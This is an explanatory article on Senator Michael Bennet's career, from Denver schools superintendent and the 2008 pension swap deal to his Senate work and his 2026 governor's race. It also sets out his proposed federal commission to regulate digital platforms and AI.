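# Michael Bennet: from Denver schools superintendent to senator on technology policy

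## What did Michael Bennet do before he entered the Senate?

Michael Bennet, a Democrat, has represented Colorado in the United States Senate since January 2009 and is the state's senior senator as of December 2026. Since 2022 he has argued for a new federal agency to regulate digital platforms, the online services (social networks, search engines, app stores) that connect users with one another or with content, goods or services. In September 2026 he and Senator Peter Welch of Vermont proposed an agency that would also review frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, before companies could release them. The proposals draw attention because they would put a standing regulator over some of the country's largest companies and make that review a condition of release. Before he entered the Senate, Bennet had worked in law, investment, city government and the Denver schools, but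 had never held elected office.

### Law, investment and city hall

Bennet grew up in Washington and earned a history degree from Wesleyan University in 1987. From 1988 to 1990 he was an aide to Richard Celeste, the governor of Ohio. He then went to Yale Law School, where he was editor-in-chief of the *Yale Law Journal*, and graduated in 1993. He clerked at the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, then worked as an associate to the Washington attorney Lloyd Cutler. Under President Clinton he was counsel to the deputy attorney general, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department, and he worked briefly in the US attorney's office in Connecticut. In *DPS finalist touts record*, a Denver Post profile, Greene (2005) counted four law jobs in less than four years and reported that legal practice bored him.

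In 1997 Bennet moved to Colorado and took an entry-level job investing money for the businessman Philip Anschutz. He could not yet read a balance sheet, according to Greene, but within six years he was managing director of the Anschutz Investment Company. Much of his work involved companies that could not pay their debts. He led the reorganization of an oil company, a process that usually means renegotiating a business's debts, and often its ownership, so that it can keep operating. He also helped combine three bankrupt theater chains into Regal Entertainment Group, then the largest theater chain in the world. He earned millions of dollars and a reputation as a turnaround specialist.

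While at Anschutz, Bennet befriended John Hickenlooper, another Wesleyan graduate, and informally advised his campaign for mayor of Denver. Bennet was the first to project a $50 million shortfall in the city budget, and a rival candidate, the city's chief accountant, later raised his own much lower estimate to match. Hickenlooper won and in 2003 made Bennet his chief of staff. Over the next two years, Greene wrote, Bennet balanced the budget, largely by changing a decades-old system for paying city workers, and negotiated a deal among the major airlines over gate access at Denver's airport. Most of the people Greene quoted on these years had worked or done business with Bennet, so the account probably favors him.

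### Denver Public Schools

Denver's voters elect a seven-member school board, which sets policy and hires a superintendent as the district's chief executive. The superintendent runs the schools from day to day and brings plans to the board for approval. In 2005 the district had about 150 schools and 73,000 pupils. According to Education Next's *What Michael Bennet Did for Denver’s Public Schools*, 31,000 of its 98,000 seats were empty, almost 16,000 pupils had left for private or suburban schools, and the district could not afford its pension contributions.

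The board unanimously chose Bennet over two veteran educators on June 27, 2005, according to Education Week's *Aide to Denver Mayor Named as Schools Chief* (2005). He had never taught in or run a school. The board already had reform plans, and member Michelle Moss said she and her colleagues expected Bennet to "tweak" them and put them into effect. Marya DeGrow, in a commentary for the Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank, wrote that the board also valued his ties to the city. Bennet told Greene that the work would be "about implementation, not the latest nuances in pedagogical theory", and that he would rely on career educators for the details. He also cited his years in corporate bankruptcy as evidence that he could calm the district's infighting. Celeste, his old employer, thought taking the job would end Bennet's chances of a political career.

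*Bennet's statement to school board members* (2005) blamed urban school systems for "timid ambition, low expectations, and bureaucratic indifference". Bennet tried to fix these problems with the Denver Plan, which he developed with educators and residents. It called for higher expectations of pupils, better training for teachers and closer work with families and neighborhoods. Before his appointment, he had described to Greene what this would involve. Principals would train to lead teaching as well as handle administration, and he would meet them every other week. Teachers would get coaching and better ways to track each pupil's progress. The district would also set out specific steps to cut truancy and dropout, and hold people to them.

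Bennet also closed schools. *Denver superintendent goes to Washington* (eSchool News, 2009) described them as struggling schools where minority students had the worst results. The district also had a financial reason to close buildings, since almost a third of its seats were empty, but the closures disrupted the same students the policy was meant to help.

Accounts differ on Bennet's role in ProComp, Denver's pay-for-performance plan, which tied part of a teacher's earnings to bonuses. eSchool News credited him with winning over teachers who had opposed the plan for years. Ujifusa (2019), in *Former Denver Schools Superintendent Michael Bennet Runs for President*, described a narrower role, writing that he negotiated changes to the plan with the union and separately started a color-coded rating system for schools. Denver's teachers went on strike for three days in February 2019, partly because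 they thought their pay depended too much on bonuses. The settlement kept some bonuses and raised base salaries by 7 to 11 percent.

Enrollment rose from 73,018 in 2005 to 75,269 in 2008 and 78,352 in 2009, with a spike in 2007 that had reversed by the next count. The dropout rate fell from 11.1 percent in 2006 to 4.5 percent in 2014, and the number of graduates grew from 2,655 to 3,608 over the same years. It is hard to say how much credit Bennet can claim for this. He had promised the district five years but stayed three and a half, until Colorado's governor appointed him to the Senate in January 2009. More than half of the period covered by the dropout and graduation figures therefore came under his successor, Tom Boasberg, a childhood friend whom Bennet had hired as chief operating officer in April 2007, according to Education Next's *Redesigning Denver's Schools*.

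Test scores are also hard to attribute to one superintendent. Colorado gave its state tests each spring, and a contributor to the liberal blog Daily Kos reasoned that the 2006 results came too early to reflect Bennet's work, while the 2010 results still partly reflected it. Denver ranked second in the nation for academic growth during Boasberg's tenure. The record is consistent with Bennet having started a recovery that Boasberg continued, but it does not separate the two men's effects from each other or from those of changes in the city.

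### The 2008 pension financing

Bennet's handling of the district's pension shortfall remained an issue after he entered politics. The district ran its own pension fund, which by early 2008 had about $398 million less than it owed in benefits. The district paid 8.5 percent a year on that gap, or $34 million, according to Professional Pensions' *Denver school defends rate swap money saver*. Bennet and Boasberg proposed to borrow at a lower rate and fill the gap at once. They also hoped to make it easier to hire teachers from elsewhere by merging the fund into the Public Employees' Retirement Association (PERA), the state system that Colorado's other districts used.

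In April 2008, with the board's approval, the district sold $750 million of certificates of participation, a type of debt structured as a lease on school buildings. According to a critic writing in the Huffington Post (2010), who cited the offering document, $397.8 million was for the pension fund, about $315 million was to replace older debt that also cost 8.5 percent, and $37 million was for fees, escrow accounts and similar items. At 8.5 percent, the pension gap and the older debt together cost about $61 million a year. At 6 percent, the rate on which the board based its approval, the $750 million would cost $45 million a year, an expected saving of about $16 million.

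A fixed-rate loan would have been simpler, but market turmoil had pushed up long-term rates, to 7.25 percent according to a defender of the deal on the politics site Colorado Pols. The district instead sold variable-rate certificates, whose interest resets periodically, and paired them with interest-rate swaps. In a swap, two parties exchange interest payments on an agreed sum without exchanging the sum itself. Denver paid the banks a fixed rate, and the banks paid Denver a floating rate, which in such swaps usually follows a market index.

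Sinnott (2010), in *Business conducts consultation with Peter Shapiro, Swap Financial Group*, a memorandum for the files of the Securities and Exchange Commission, preserved an adviser's explanation of how such deals work and fail. Leaving fees aside, the borrower's cost comes to:

*fixed swap rate + (rate on the certificates − floating rate from the banks)*

In a hypothetical example, the fixed rate is 5 percent and both floating rates are 3 percent. The floating payments cancel and the district pays 5 percent. If market rates rise to 7 percent, both floating rates rise together and the district still pays 5 percent. But if investors come to distrust the certificates and demand 6 percent while the banks' payments stay at 3 percent, the district's cost rises to 8 percent. The swap protects against a general rise in interest rates, but not against a loss of confidence in the borrower's own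 debt or in the banks and insurers that back it.

That confidence disappeared almost immediately. The market for auction-rate securities, another kind of debt with resetting rates, had frozen two months before Denver's sale. The district's bond insurer then ran into trouble, the certificates failed to sell, and the district had to pay penalty rates. Its total cost for the first fiscal year reached 8.59 percent, slightly more than the charge it had borrowed to avoid.

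Falling interest rates also made the swaps expensive to leave. If a borrower has agreed to pay 5 percent for decades and a new swap would cost 4 percent, it must compensate the bank for the difference over all the remaining years in order to leave. On a $750 million swap, each percentage point is worth $7.5 million a year.

The New York Times ran a front-page story on the pension deal in August 2010, while Bennet was campaigning to keep his Senate seat. By then, the district had paid $115 million in interest and fees, at least $25 million more than it had anticipated, and would owe the banks $81 million if it ended the deal. *Denver Pension Deal Raises Questions* (Aarons, 2010) relays these figures and the replies. Bennet said that the newspaper "just got it wrong" and had let his primary opponent's attacks influence its coverage. He wrote to the Colorado Independent that the deal had put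 almost $20 million more into classrooms (*Bennet says Times got DPS deal wrong*).

In a fuller reply, preserved with Sinnott's memorandum, the district argued that it would have paid $136 million over the same period without the financing, so it was still more than $20 million ahead. It gave its current rate as 6.1 percent, compared with the 7.12 percent in the Times, and pointed out that it had used the same structure in 2005, before Bennet arrived. Peter Shapiro, the adviser in the memorandum, found this reply credible. Denver was not his client, although his firm made its money from swaps.

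The Times compared the deal's cost with what the district had expected to pay, while the district compared it with what doing nothing would have cost. A comparison with fixed-rate debt is arguably fairer than either. At 7.25 percent, $750 million would have cost roughly $122 million over those months, so Denver was still slightly ahead in cash terms in 2010. That comparison leaves out the $81 million bill for exiting the deal, which the district eventually had to do.

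The pension side of the plan also had problems. It assumed that money paid into the fund would earn about 8.5 percent a year. The district made its deposit on April 24, 2008, and the fund lost 24.3 percent that year, according to the Denver Public Schools Retirement System's *2008 Comprehensive Annual Financial Report*. Even with the deposit, the fund ended the year with 84.3 percent of the assets it needed, down from 87.7 percent a year earlier.

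Some of the relief to the classroom budget came from pension contributions that the district would have to make up later. After the merger with PERA, state law let Denver subtract its debt payments from its pension contributions. Chalkbeat calculated in *Reason to worry about DPS pension* (2010) that this cut the 2010 contribution from $80.4 million to $6.8 million. Boasberg objected that the answer depended on the starting date, since the district had put in $400 million at the outset.

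The district unwound the deal in two steps. Dexia, a Belgian-French bank that was a partner in the deal, was due to withdraw in April 2011, which forced the board to act. It voted 7–0 to move half the debt to a fixed rate. Including termination payments and fees, that half cost 8.4 percent, according to Chalkbeat's *Unanimous vote on DPS pension*, only slightly less than the original 8.5 percent. Draper (2013), in *DPS taking steps to settle 2008 debt deal*, reported that the district paid JPMorgan nearly $42 million to end the swaps on that half. Critics in Chalkbeat's *Adding up DPS pension costs* (2012) complained that the district had spent $152 million on interest and fees before the refinancing, had repaid no principal, and now owed more than $800 million.

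In April 2013 the district converted the other half and paid $146.6 million to end the remaining swaps. Preston (2013) calculated in *Denver Pays Wall Street $216 Million as Swaps Fail* that the district had paid a total of $215.6 million since 2008 to leave swaps and sell bonds, or 29 percent of the original borrowing.

Boasberg maintained that the deals had still saved about $78 million compared with what the benefits would otherwise have cost. John MacPherson, a former employee of the pension fund, told Preston that the deals would add $1 billion to pension costs over the life of the loans, compared with merging into the state system. Jeannie Kaplan, a board member who had voted for the borrowing, came to think that public bodies should stay out of such transactions. Bennet had left for Washington nine months after the sale, so Boasberg and the board decided when to exit and at what price.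 But Bennet had helped persuade the board to take on the risk, two months after a closely related market had frozen.

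## How did Bennet reach the Senate, and what has he run for since?

In December 2008, President-elect Barack Obama chose Senator Ken Salazar of Colorado as his interior secretary. Colorado's governor, Democrat Bill Ritter, had the power to fill the seat, and on January 3, 2009, he announced that he would appoint Bennet, who was still running the Denver schools.

### The appointment

More than a dozen people wanted the seat, including Hickenlooper, Congressman Ed Perlmutter and Andrew Romanoff, then speaker of the state House of Representatives. Bennet had never run for office, and the choice surprised people in both parties, according to CBS News' *Denver Schools Chief To Replace Salazar*. The political consultant Floyd Ciruli thought it risky for the Democrats, who would have to spend millions defending the seat in 2010 with the least politically experienced person on the list. He doubted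 that anyone knew Bennet's views on anything except education. The state Republican chairman called the choice "perplexing."

Ritter told The Colorado Sun (2025) why he chose Bennet. The two had worked together when Ritter was Denver's district attorney and Bennet was the mayor's chief of staff, because the city controlled the district attorney's budget. Bennet later advised Ritter's campaign for governor on education. During that campaign, Ritter watched from the back of a tense meeting as Bennet defended a school closure, and he liked how Bennet handled it. Before filling the Senate seat, Ritter phoned four former Colorado senators, two from each party, to ask what makes a good senator. They stressed intellect. Bennet talked comfortably about the Middle East and foreign policy in his interview, which convinced Ritter that he had the intellect for the job.

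Bennet's obscurity may also have helped him. He opened his interview with Ritter by saying that "nobody will be mad at you" if Ritter chose someone else, according to Patrick Doyle's profile in the Denver magazine *5280*, excerpted by Longreads.

National Democrats preferred other candidates. The Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, had left Bennet out of its poll on possible appointees. Ritter recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer of New York was unhappy with the choice, then phoned during the 2010 campaign to apologize for having doubted it. Ritter gave this account after Bennet had won three elections. Obama kept out of the selection, perhaps because federal agents had just arrested the governor of Illinois for trying to sell Obama's old seat. After Ritter had decided, Obama praised Bennet as a leading education reformer in *Statement by the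 President-Elect on the Appointment of Michael Bennet* (2009).

Bennet took office on January 21, 2009. Ritter's executive order, *Appointment as United States Senator* (2009), appointed him only until voters elected someone at the next general election, so he had less than two years to learn how to run for office.

### Three Senate elections

Romanoff entered the Democratic primary against Bennet in September 2009. Obama endorsed Bennet, who raised $7 million and had four times as much cash as Romanoff. Bennet won the primary on August 10, 2010, days after the Denver pension deal became national news.

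His Republican opponent that November was Ken Buck, a district attorney. Bennet attacked Buck as an extremist who opposed abortion and the direct election of senators, while Buck and his allies called Bennet a big spender. The candidates spent about $15 million between them and outside groups spent another $30 million, making the race one of the most expensive in the country. Bennet won 48.1 percent to 46.4 percent, a margin of fewer than 29,000 votes.

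Bennet won his next two elections more easily. In 2016 he beat Darryl Glenn, a county commissioner, by 50 percent to 44. In 2022 he beat Joe O'Dea, a businessman who had criticized Donald Trump, by 55.9 percent to 41.3. His margins grew partly because Colorado was turning solidly Democratic over the same years. No Republican has won a statewide race there since 2016.

From 2013 to 2015 Bennet also chaired the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, whose poll four years earlier had not included him. In the 2014 elections, Democrats lost their Senate majority and Mark Udall, Colorado's other senator, lost his seat, which made Bennet the state's senior senator.

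### Immigration, children and health insurance

Outside technology, Bennet has put much of his effort into three policies, one of which is immigration reform. In 2013 he was one of the "Gang of Eight", four Democratic and four Republican senators who wrote a bill combining tighter border security with a path to citizenship for people in the country illegally. It passed the Senate 68 to 32 but stalled in the House, where the Republican majority opposed it.

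He has also worked for years to expand the child tax credit, which lowers a family's income tax for each child. Such a credit helps the poorest parents least if they owe too little tax to use it. In December 2019, Bennet and the Republican senator Mitt Romney proposed a child allowance, a payment to parents regardless of their tax bill. Bennet was still pressing for a permanent expansion of the credit in April 2025, according to ABC News' *US Sen. Bennet says he's running for Colorado governor*.

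On health care, Bennet and Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia proposed Medicare-X, a public option, or government insurance plan, that people could buy instead of a private one on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. They would model it on Medicare, the federal program for older Americans. Bernie Sanders's rival plan, Medicare for All, would have moved nearly everyone onto government insurance.

### The 2020 presidential run

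Bennet briefly became nationally known on January 24, 2019, during a partial shutdown of the federal government. After Senator Ted Cruz of Texas lamented the shutdown's effect on first responders, Bennet answered with an unplanned 25-minute speech. He said he did not believe Cruz's concern was sincere, recalling that Cruz had led a 16-day shutdown in 2013 while Colorado was dealing with floods. Within eight hours, the speech was the most-watched Senate floor speech in the history of C-SPAN, the channel that broadcasts Congress.

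On May 2 he announced that he was running for president. He ran as a moderate, offering Medicare-X as an alternative to Medicare for All. He also wanted to change how politics works. He had supported a ban on members of Congress becoming lobbyists since entering the Senate, according to his Senate office's *Bennet Joins U.S Senate Rules Committee* (2023). He also favors a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts on elections.

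Bennet's presidential campaign drew little support. He qualified for the first two rounds of debates, speaking for about 8 minutes in June 2019 and 11 in July, but missed every later round. He received 164 votes in the Iowa caucuses and 958 in the New Hampshire primary on February 11, 2020, and withdrew that night. His highest vote share in any state was 2.31 percent, in Louisiana, which voted after he withdrew.

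### What his committees let him do on technology

Senators do much of their detailed work in committees, which hold hearings, amend bills and decide whether to send them to the full Senate. Bennet sits on the Intelligence, Rules, Finance and Agriculture committees.

Bennet joined the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2019, replacing Joe Manchin of West Virginia, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The committee oversees the spy agencies, so its members receive classified material on matters such as cyberattacks and foreign propaganda on social networks, though they sometimes have to press for it. *Bennet, Senate Intel Committee Colleagues Call on Director of National Intelligence* (2019), from Bennet's Senate office, describes a letter in which they asked the director to show every member the required reports on foreign interference in US elections. Bennet was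 still on the committee in January 2025, according to the Democrats' new assignments in the Congressional Record (2025).

Michael Bennet joined the Senate Rules Committee, which oversees federal elections, in January 2023. His office gave disinformation on social media as one of his reasons. On the committee he can work on deceptive AI-generated material in campaigns, but not on general regulation of the companies that produce or carry it.

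He was already on Finance and Agriculture by then. Finance writes tax and trade law, which covers tariffs on computer chips and the treatment of digital services in trade agreements. Agriculture oversees the markets for futures, contracts that farmers have long used to fix a price in advance, and now oversees newer markets as well. One of its subcommittees handles derivatives and digital assets, according to the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Boozman, Klobuchar Announce Subcommittee Leadership for 119th Congress*. National Journal's *Memo to freshman members* (2026) predicted that the House and Senate agriculture committees would play a big role in overseeing cryptocurrency, data centers and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

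None of these four committees handled Bennet's main technology bill, the Digital Platform Commission Act, which would create a regulator for digital platforms. In 2022 the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, of which Bennet was not a member. His office's list of the committees he was keeping in January 2023 does not include Commerce, and the committee's *Commerce Committee Announces Subcommittee Memberships*, from the following month, lists Colorado's other senator, Hickenlooper, but not Bennet. Bennet therefore had to persuade colleagues to question witnesses on his bill in that committee, offer amendments and vote to advance it, because he could not do so himself.

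### The 2026 race for governor

On April 11, 2025, Bennet announced that he was running for governor of Colorado, where term limits prevented Jared Polis, a Democrat, from running again. Bennet had grown frustrated with Congress's failure to act, and he told the Associated Press that the best place to fight President Trump was "from the state of Colorado". He also promised to make housing faster and easier to build and to lower the cost of health care, and he later made promises about AI chatbots.

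Bennet was the clear favorite. Hickenlooper, most of Colorado's House Democrats and the mayor of Denver endorsed him, and other prominent Democrats stayed out of the race. In June 2025 his campaign released a poll that put him 31 points ahead of Phil Weiser, the state attorney general, who had entered the race in January. The two agreed on most things, and Weiser had endorsed Bennet's platform bill in 2022. According to Michigan Public's *In Colorado primaries, a democratic socialist wins; Bennet's governor bid ends* (2026), each man tried to look like the tougher opponent of Trump. Weiser could point to more than 60 lawsuits against the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Phil Weiser holds off Sen. Michael Bennet* (2026), and he attacked Bennet for voting to confirm some of Trump's appointees. Bennet replied that Weiser had failed to join some suits that other Democratic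 attorneys general filed.

Bennet also had far more outside money behind him. A super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with the candidate, raised about $11 million to support him, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). More than $5.1 million came from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and the group spent the money attacking Weiser. Weiser's super PAC raised $1.4 million. Weiser's own campaign raised more than Bennet's, about $6.8 million to $5 million, and Bennet lent his campaign another $1 million near the end. Altogether, Bennet's side had about $17 million and Weiser's about $8 million. The outside money was awkward for Bennet, who wanted to overturn *Citizens United*, and Weiser used it against him. In his victory speech, Weiser said that "out-of-state billionaires" would not decide Colorado's future.

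Weiser beat Bennet in the primary for governor on June 30, 2026, by about 13 percentage points. The Colorado Sun found only one other sitting senator in modern times who had lost a primary for governor, Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas, who challenged an incumbent in 2010.

Bennet lost his large lead partly because much of it had rested on name recognition, which Weiser could build by campaigning across the state while Bennet was in Washington. Bennet had kept his Senate seat during the campaign and insisted to Axios, in *Michael Bennet pledges to defeat "Trumpism" in bid for governor*, that he would remain a full-time senator. He also never found a short answer to why he wanted to leave the Senate while Trump was president. When a woman in Englewood asked him why two weeks before the vote, he replied, "Partly, it was where I thought I could be most useful." His full explanation won her over,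 but he could not give it to every voter in person.

His plan for his Senate seat made this harder, because voters who were unsure about losing him also had to trust him to pick his successor. Bennet told The Colorado Sun in 2025 that he planned to stay in the Senate until he became governor and then choose the replacement himself. If he had resigned early, Polis would have named the next senator.

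Others saw a national revolt against established Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) grouped Bennet's defeat with that of a veteran Denver congresswoman, who lost the same day to Melat Kiros, a 29-year-old democratic socialist. *Colorado 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026), a client note from the law firm Brownstein, also mentioned Democrats' anger at Polis for pardoning Tina Peters, a former county clerk who had denied the 2020 election result. When Bennet launched his campaign, he had praised Polis's recent work.

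The mood surely lost Bennet votes, but it does not explain the result well on its own. Weiser had been attorney general for eight years, and Bennet was to his left on climate and health care. Hickenlooper, a sitting senator and former governor, easily beat a progressive challenger the same day. Unlike Bennet, he was running to stay in the Senate. Nobody has published a survey that separates these causes, but Bennet's decision to leave Washington looks like the problem most specific to him.

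Weiser went on to win the general election in November, as Paul reported in *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx* (2026).

### Back in the Senate

Bennet's term runs until January 2029. In his concession speech he said he did not regret the campaign, and The Colorado Sun reported that it was unclear whether he would seek reelection in 2028. Hickenlooper said he would try to persuade Bennet to "reinvest himself in the Senate".

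Democrats gained four seats in the November 2026 elections and will control the Senate from January 2027 with at least 51 of its 100 members, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). The majority party chairs every committee, and a chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. In September, farm leaders already expected that Bennet might lead the Agriculture Committee, according to National Journal's *Rural voters' disaffection with Trump could mean big changes* (2026). By late November he was competing for the post with Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to KXEL's *Brown, Bennet compete for Senate Agriculture Committee chairmanship* (2026).

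Winning would give Bennet direct influence over cryptocurrency and prediction markets. It would help less with his bill to create a technology regulator. If the Senate sends that bill to the Commerce Committee again, another Democrat will decide whether it gets a hearing. Trump could also veto anything Congress passes before he leaves office in January 2029, the same month Bennet's term ends.

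## Why did Bennet propose a federal commission for digital platforms, and how would it work?

Bennet became interested in digital platforms because of Russian propaganda. He joined the Intelligence Committee in 2019, while it was investigating Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and began urging social media companies to police themselves better. In May 2022 he instead proposed regulating them through an independent commission, a federal agency whose several appointed members write and enforce rules for an industry.

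### From Russian propaganda to a regulator

In August 2019, while running for president, Bennet released *Dividing America: How Russia Hacked Social Media and Democracy*, a book of propaganda that Russia had spread to American users. For a donation of any size, his campaign offered to send a copy to Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader, who was blocking votes on election security bills, according to Bennet for America's *Michael Bennet Releases Graphic New Book on Russian Election Interference* (2019). Bennet also promised to hold companies responsible for removing bots and fake accounts run by hostile governments, but did not name an agency to enforce this.

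Bennet wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, three times in 2020. The February letter concerned harm abroad (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet Responds to Facebook Calling for More Responsibility for its Damage*, 2020). In Myanmar, military leaders used Facebook to inflame hatred of the Rohingya minority. More than two years after the first warnings, the company reportedly had four Burmese speakers reviewing content for 7.3 million users. In July, Bennet and then-Senator Kamala Harris asked what Facebook would do about false claims by President Trump and other officials, including claims about mail-in voting (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2020). Fourteen other senators signed the third letter, which concerned hate speech, according to the Colorado Times Recorder (2020).

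Such letters can embarrass a company but cannot force it to change. Bennet kept writing them even after he had proposed a regulator. On February 2, 2023, he asked Apple and Google to remove TikTok from their app stores because Chinese law obliges its parent company, ByteDance, to help the state's intelligence services. This left a national security decision to the two companies. TikTok had more than 100 million American users, according to his office's *Bennet Urges Apple, Google to Remove TikTok from App Stores* (2023).

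Three days later, in *Social Media and Democracy*, a speech in Boulder, Bennet (2023) gave two more reasons for his concern. He was convinced that the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol would not have happened without social media. He also worried about children, and recalled mothers in the Mississippi Delta who told him their kids no longer read because no book could compete with a phone.

The evidence for these harms varies. Investigators documented the Russian campaign in detail. Bennet cited a finding that girls who use social media heavily report depression two to three times as often as other girls, but depression could also lead girls to spend more time online. He later acknowledged that social media was not the only cause.

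### The case for a new agency

Others had proposed a platform regulator before Bennet. His bill drew on *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, a 2019 book by Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge. Peter Welch, then a congressman, had been circulating a similar proposal in the House since March 2021.

Congress last passed a major law on technology or telecommunications in 1996, before many of today's largest platforms existed. Since then, it has offered "narrow, reactive solutions", according to the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022*, a one-page summary from Bennet's office. Bennet argues that a better statute would soon be outdated because the products change faster than Congress can amend the law.

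The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department do most of the policing of digital platforms. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the Justice Department also brings antitrust cases. Bennet argued that both lack specialist staff and have the whole economy to watch. They also work case by case, usually after the harm is done, when the industry needs rules in advance. The laws they enforce do not cover everything that worried him. Antitrust reform, for example, would not stop an algorithm from addicting young people, his spokesperson told TechTarget in *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms*.

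Earlier Congresses responded to similar problems in other industries by creating new agencies. They established the Food and Drug Administration in 1906, after Upton Sinclair exposed conditions in meatpacking; the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934; and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022) presents the new commission as the next such agency. Bennet added that if the United States did not write rules for platforms, China and the European Union would.

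Bennet's argument is weakest where it moves from the FTC's shortcomings to the need for a new agency, because Congress could instead give the FTC more experts and power. Hendrix (2022) pointed out in *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* that a House bill from the same year would have done roughly that by creating a platform bureau inside the FTC. Bennet's answer depends on the claim that an agency responsible for the whole economy will never give platforms sustained attention.

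### What the commission could do

The president would appoint five commissioners to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. They would prioritize hiring people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and data science. The bill authorized $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million by the fifth.

The commission would cover most digital platforms, but not news organizations or small platform businesses. It could write binding rules, demand information from companies, hold hearings, fund research and impose penalties. Its aims would range from competition and consumer protection to "a robust and competitive marketplace of ideas", a much wider mandate than the FTC's.

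An 18-member Code Council would draft technical standards and codes of conduct. Six members would come from the platforms, six from public interest groups, universities and similar bodies, and six from technical fields. The commission would decide whether to adopt, change or reject each draft, and could also write rules without the council.

The commission could designate a service run by one of the largest companies as a systemically important digital platform, which would subject it to additional oversight, rules and merger review. A hypothetical social network can illustrate the process under the U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), which kept most of the 2022 design.

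Suppose the network has 150 million American users and $100 billion in annual revenue worldwide. It is open to the public, its users interact heavily, and it operates across state lines, so it meets three of the four tests for designation. The fourth test is a significant national economic, social or political impact. The commission must first define this through a public rulemaking, in which it may consider factors such as market power, daily users and influence over the news. If the network's impact meets that definition, the commission must designate it.

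Within 180 days of the Senate confirming a third commissioner, the commission must decide whether to write rules for designated platforms on a list of subjects. These include letting users move their data elsewhere, making services work with one another, and preventing harmful bias in recommendation systems. The commission could decide to write none of these rules, and designation by itself does not change how a platform operates.

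The commission could, for example, require regular public reports on how harmful content spreads and what each platform is doing about it. If the Code Council drafted the rule, it would have to take at least 180 days, and the commission would then have to accept public comments for at least 45 more. The commission would therefore have to wait at least seven months or so before adopting the draft, and it would also have to follow the usual federal rulemaking procedure.

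The network then publishes a report that leaves out its own research on self-harm videos. A parent learns of this and complains to the commission, without having to show any direct damage. The commission forwards the complaint to the network, which can settle the matter by repairing the harm. If the network refuses, the commission investigates, using its power to demand internal data, and must issue an order within 180 days of the complaint. The commission can order the network to stop the violation or compensate victims, and can go to court if the network disobeys.

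If the network broke the rule knowingly, it also owes a civil penalty, which the commission sets high enough to deter another violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offense. Total penalties in a year cannot exceed 15 percent of the network's global revenue for the previous year, or $15 billion for this network. The network has 30 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals.

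The parent could also have skipped the commission and sued in federal court if the violation had caused damage. A state attorney general could sue on behalf of residents.

If the network tried to buy another company in a deal large enough to require federal notice, the commission would receive the filing and could advise the FTC and the Justice Department. The two agencies would have to give that advice substantial weight, and they could reject the deal even if it broke no antitrust law, for example because it threatened the marketplace of ideas.

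### The 2023 version and Sam Altman

Bennet reintroduced the bill on May 18, 2023, with Welch, who had since moved to the Senate. The 2022 bill had treated algorithms mainly as systems that decide what users see. The new version explicitly covered AI, adding systems that make decisions or generate content, and it defined platforms to include services whose content comes mainly from algorithms. A chatbot might have counted under the old definition as a service offered directly to users, but the new wording made this much clearer. The bill would also let the commission require the largest platforms to submit their algorithms to audits and explain how they work.

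Two other additions concerned children. Within 180 days of having three confirmed commissioners, the commission would have to establish an age-appropriate design code, with privacy standards and a list of prohibited design features, and begin developing standards for verifying users' ages. The deadline for the code looks hard to meet, since a new agency would have to hire staff, draft the code, take comments and complete a formal rulemaking in six months.

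Two days earlier, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should regulate AI, perhaps through a new agency. Bennet's idea "gained steam" after the hearing, according to Axios, although Republicans remained hard to persuade. Altman supported an agency to oversee AI, not one with power over social networks and app stores, but his support still made a new technology regulator sound less like an attack on the industry.

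Bennet argued for the commission on the Senate floor on June 21. He said that senators do not vote on drug approvals or write safety guidelines for airlines, so they should not expect to regulate AI themselves. He described the commission as "an FCC for digital platforms" that would put the public "in a negotiation" with companies that had so far set their own terms. He also feared that AI would go unregulated, as social media had for 20 years. His office's *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023) records that he welcomed a broader debate on AI and admitted he had no "monopoly on wisdom".

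### Supporters and critics

Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, called the bill "visionary" and praised its more flexible model of regulation. Public Knowledge endorsed the proposed commission as a full-time "cop on the beat". Phil Weiser, who defeated Bennet for governor four years later, said that states were already acting against large platforms but that effective oversight would ultimately require a federal framework.

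Critics warned of capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. *Everyone's Got Terrible Regulations For Internet Companies*, a Techdirt blog post attacking the 2022 bill, pointed to how often telecom companies have controlled the FCC. Marshall Van Alstyne, a Boston University professor, told TechTarget that the industry would outspend nearly any public body. He preferred making platforms more transparent so that their competitors could report abuses. Some of the companies had welcomed a regulator. Zuckerberg told Welch in 2021 that one could be "very effective", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, preferred one to piecemeal laws, according to *Senator to introduce bill giving Big Tech its own federal watchdog*, a Washington Post report (Zakrzewski, 2022).

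The bill addresses capture, though it protects better against financial conflicts than against the industry's influence over the drafting of rules. Commissioners and their immediate families could not own shares in companies that the commission significantly regulates, and no one could waive that rule for a commissioner. Feld told Zakrzewski that having members from both parties would make the agency more independent. But the platforms would hold a third of the seats on the Code Council, including at least three for the largest platforms, and the bill adds no restriction of its own on commissioners who later join a platform.

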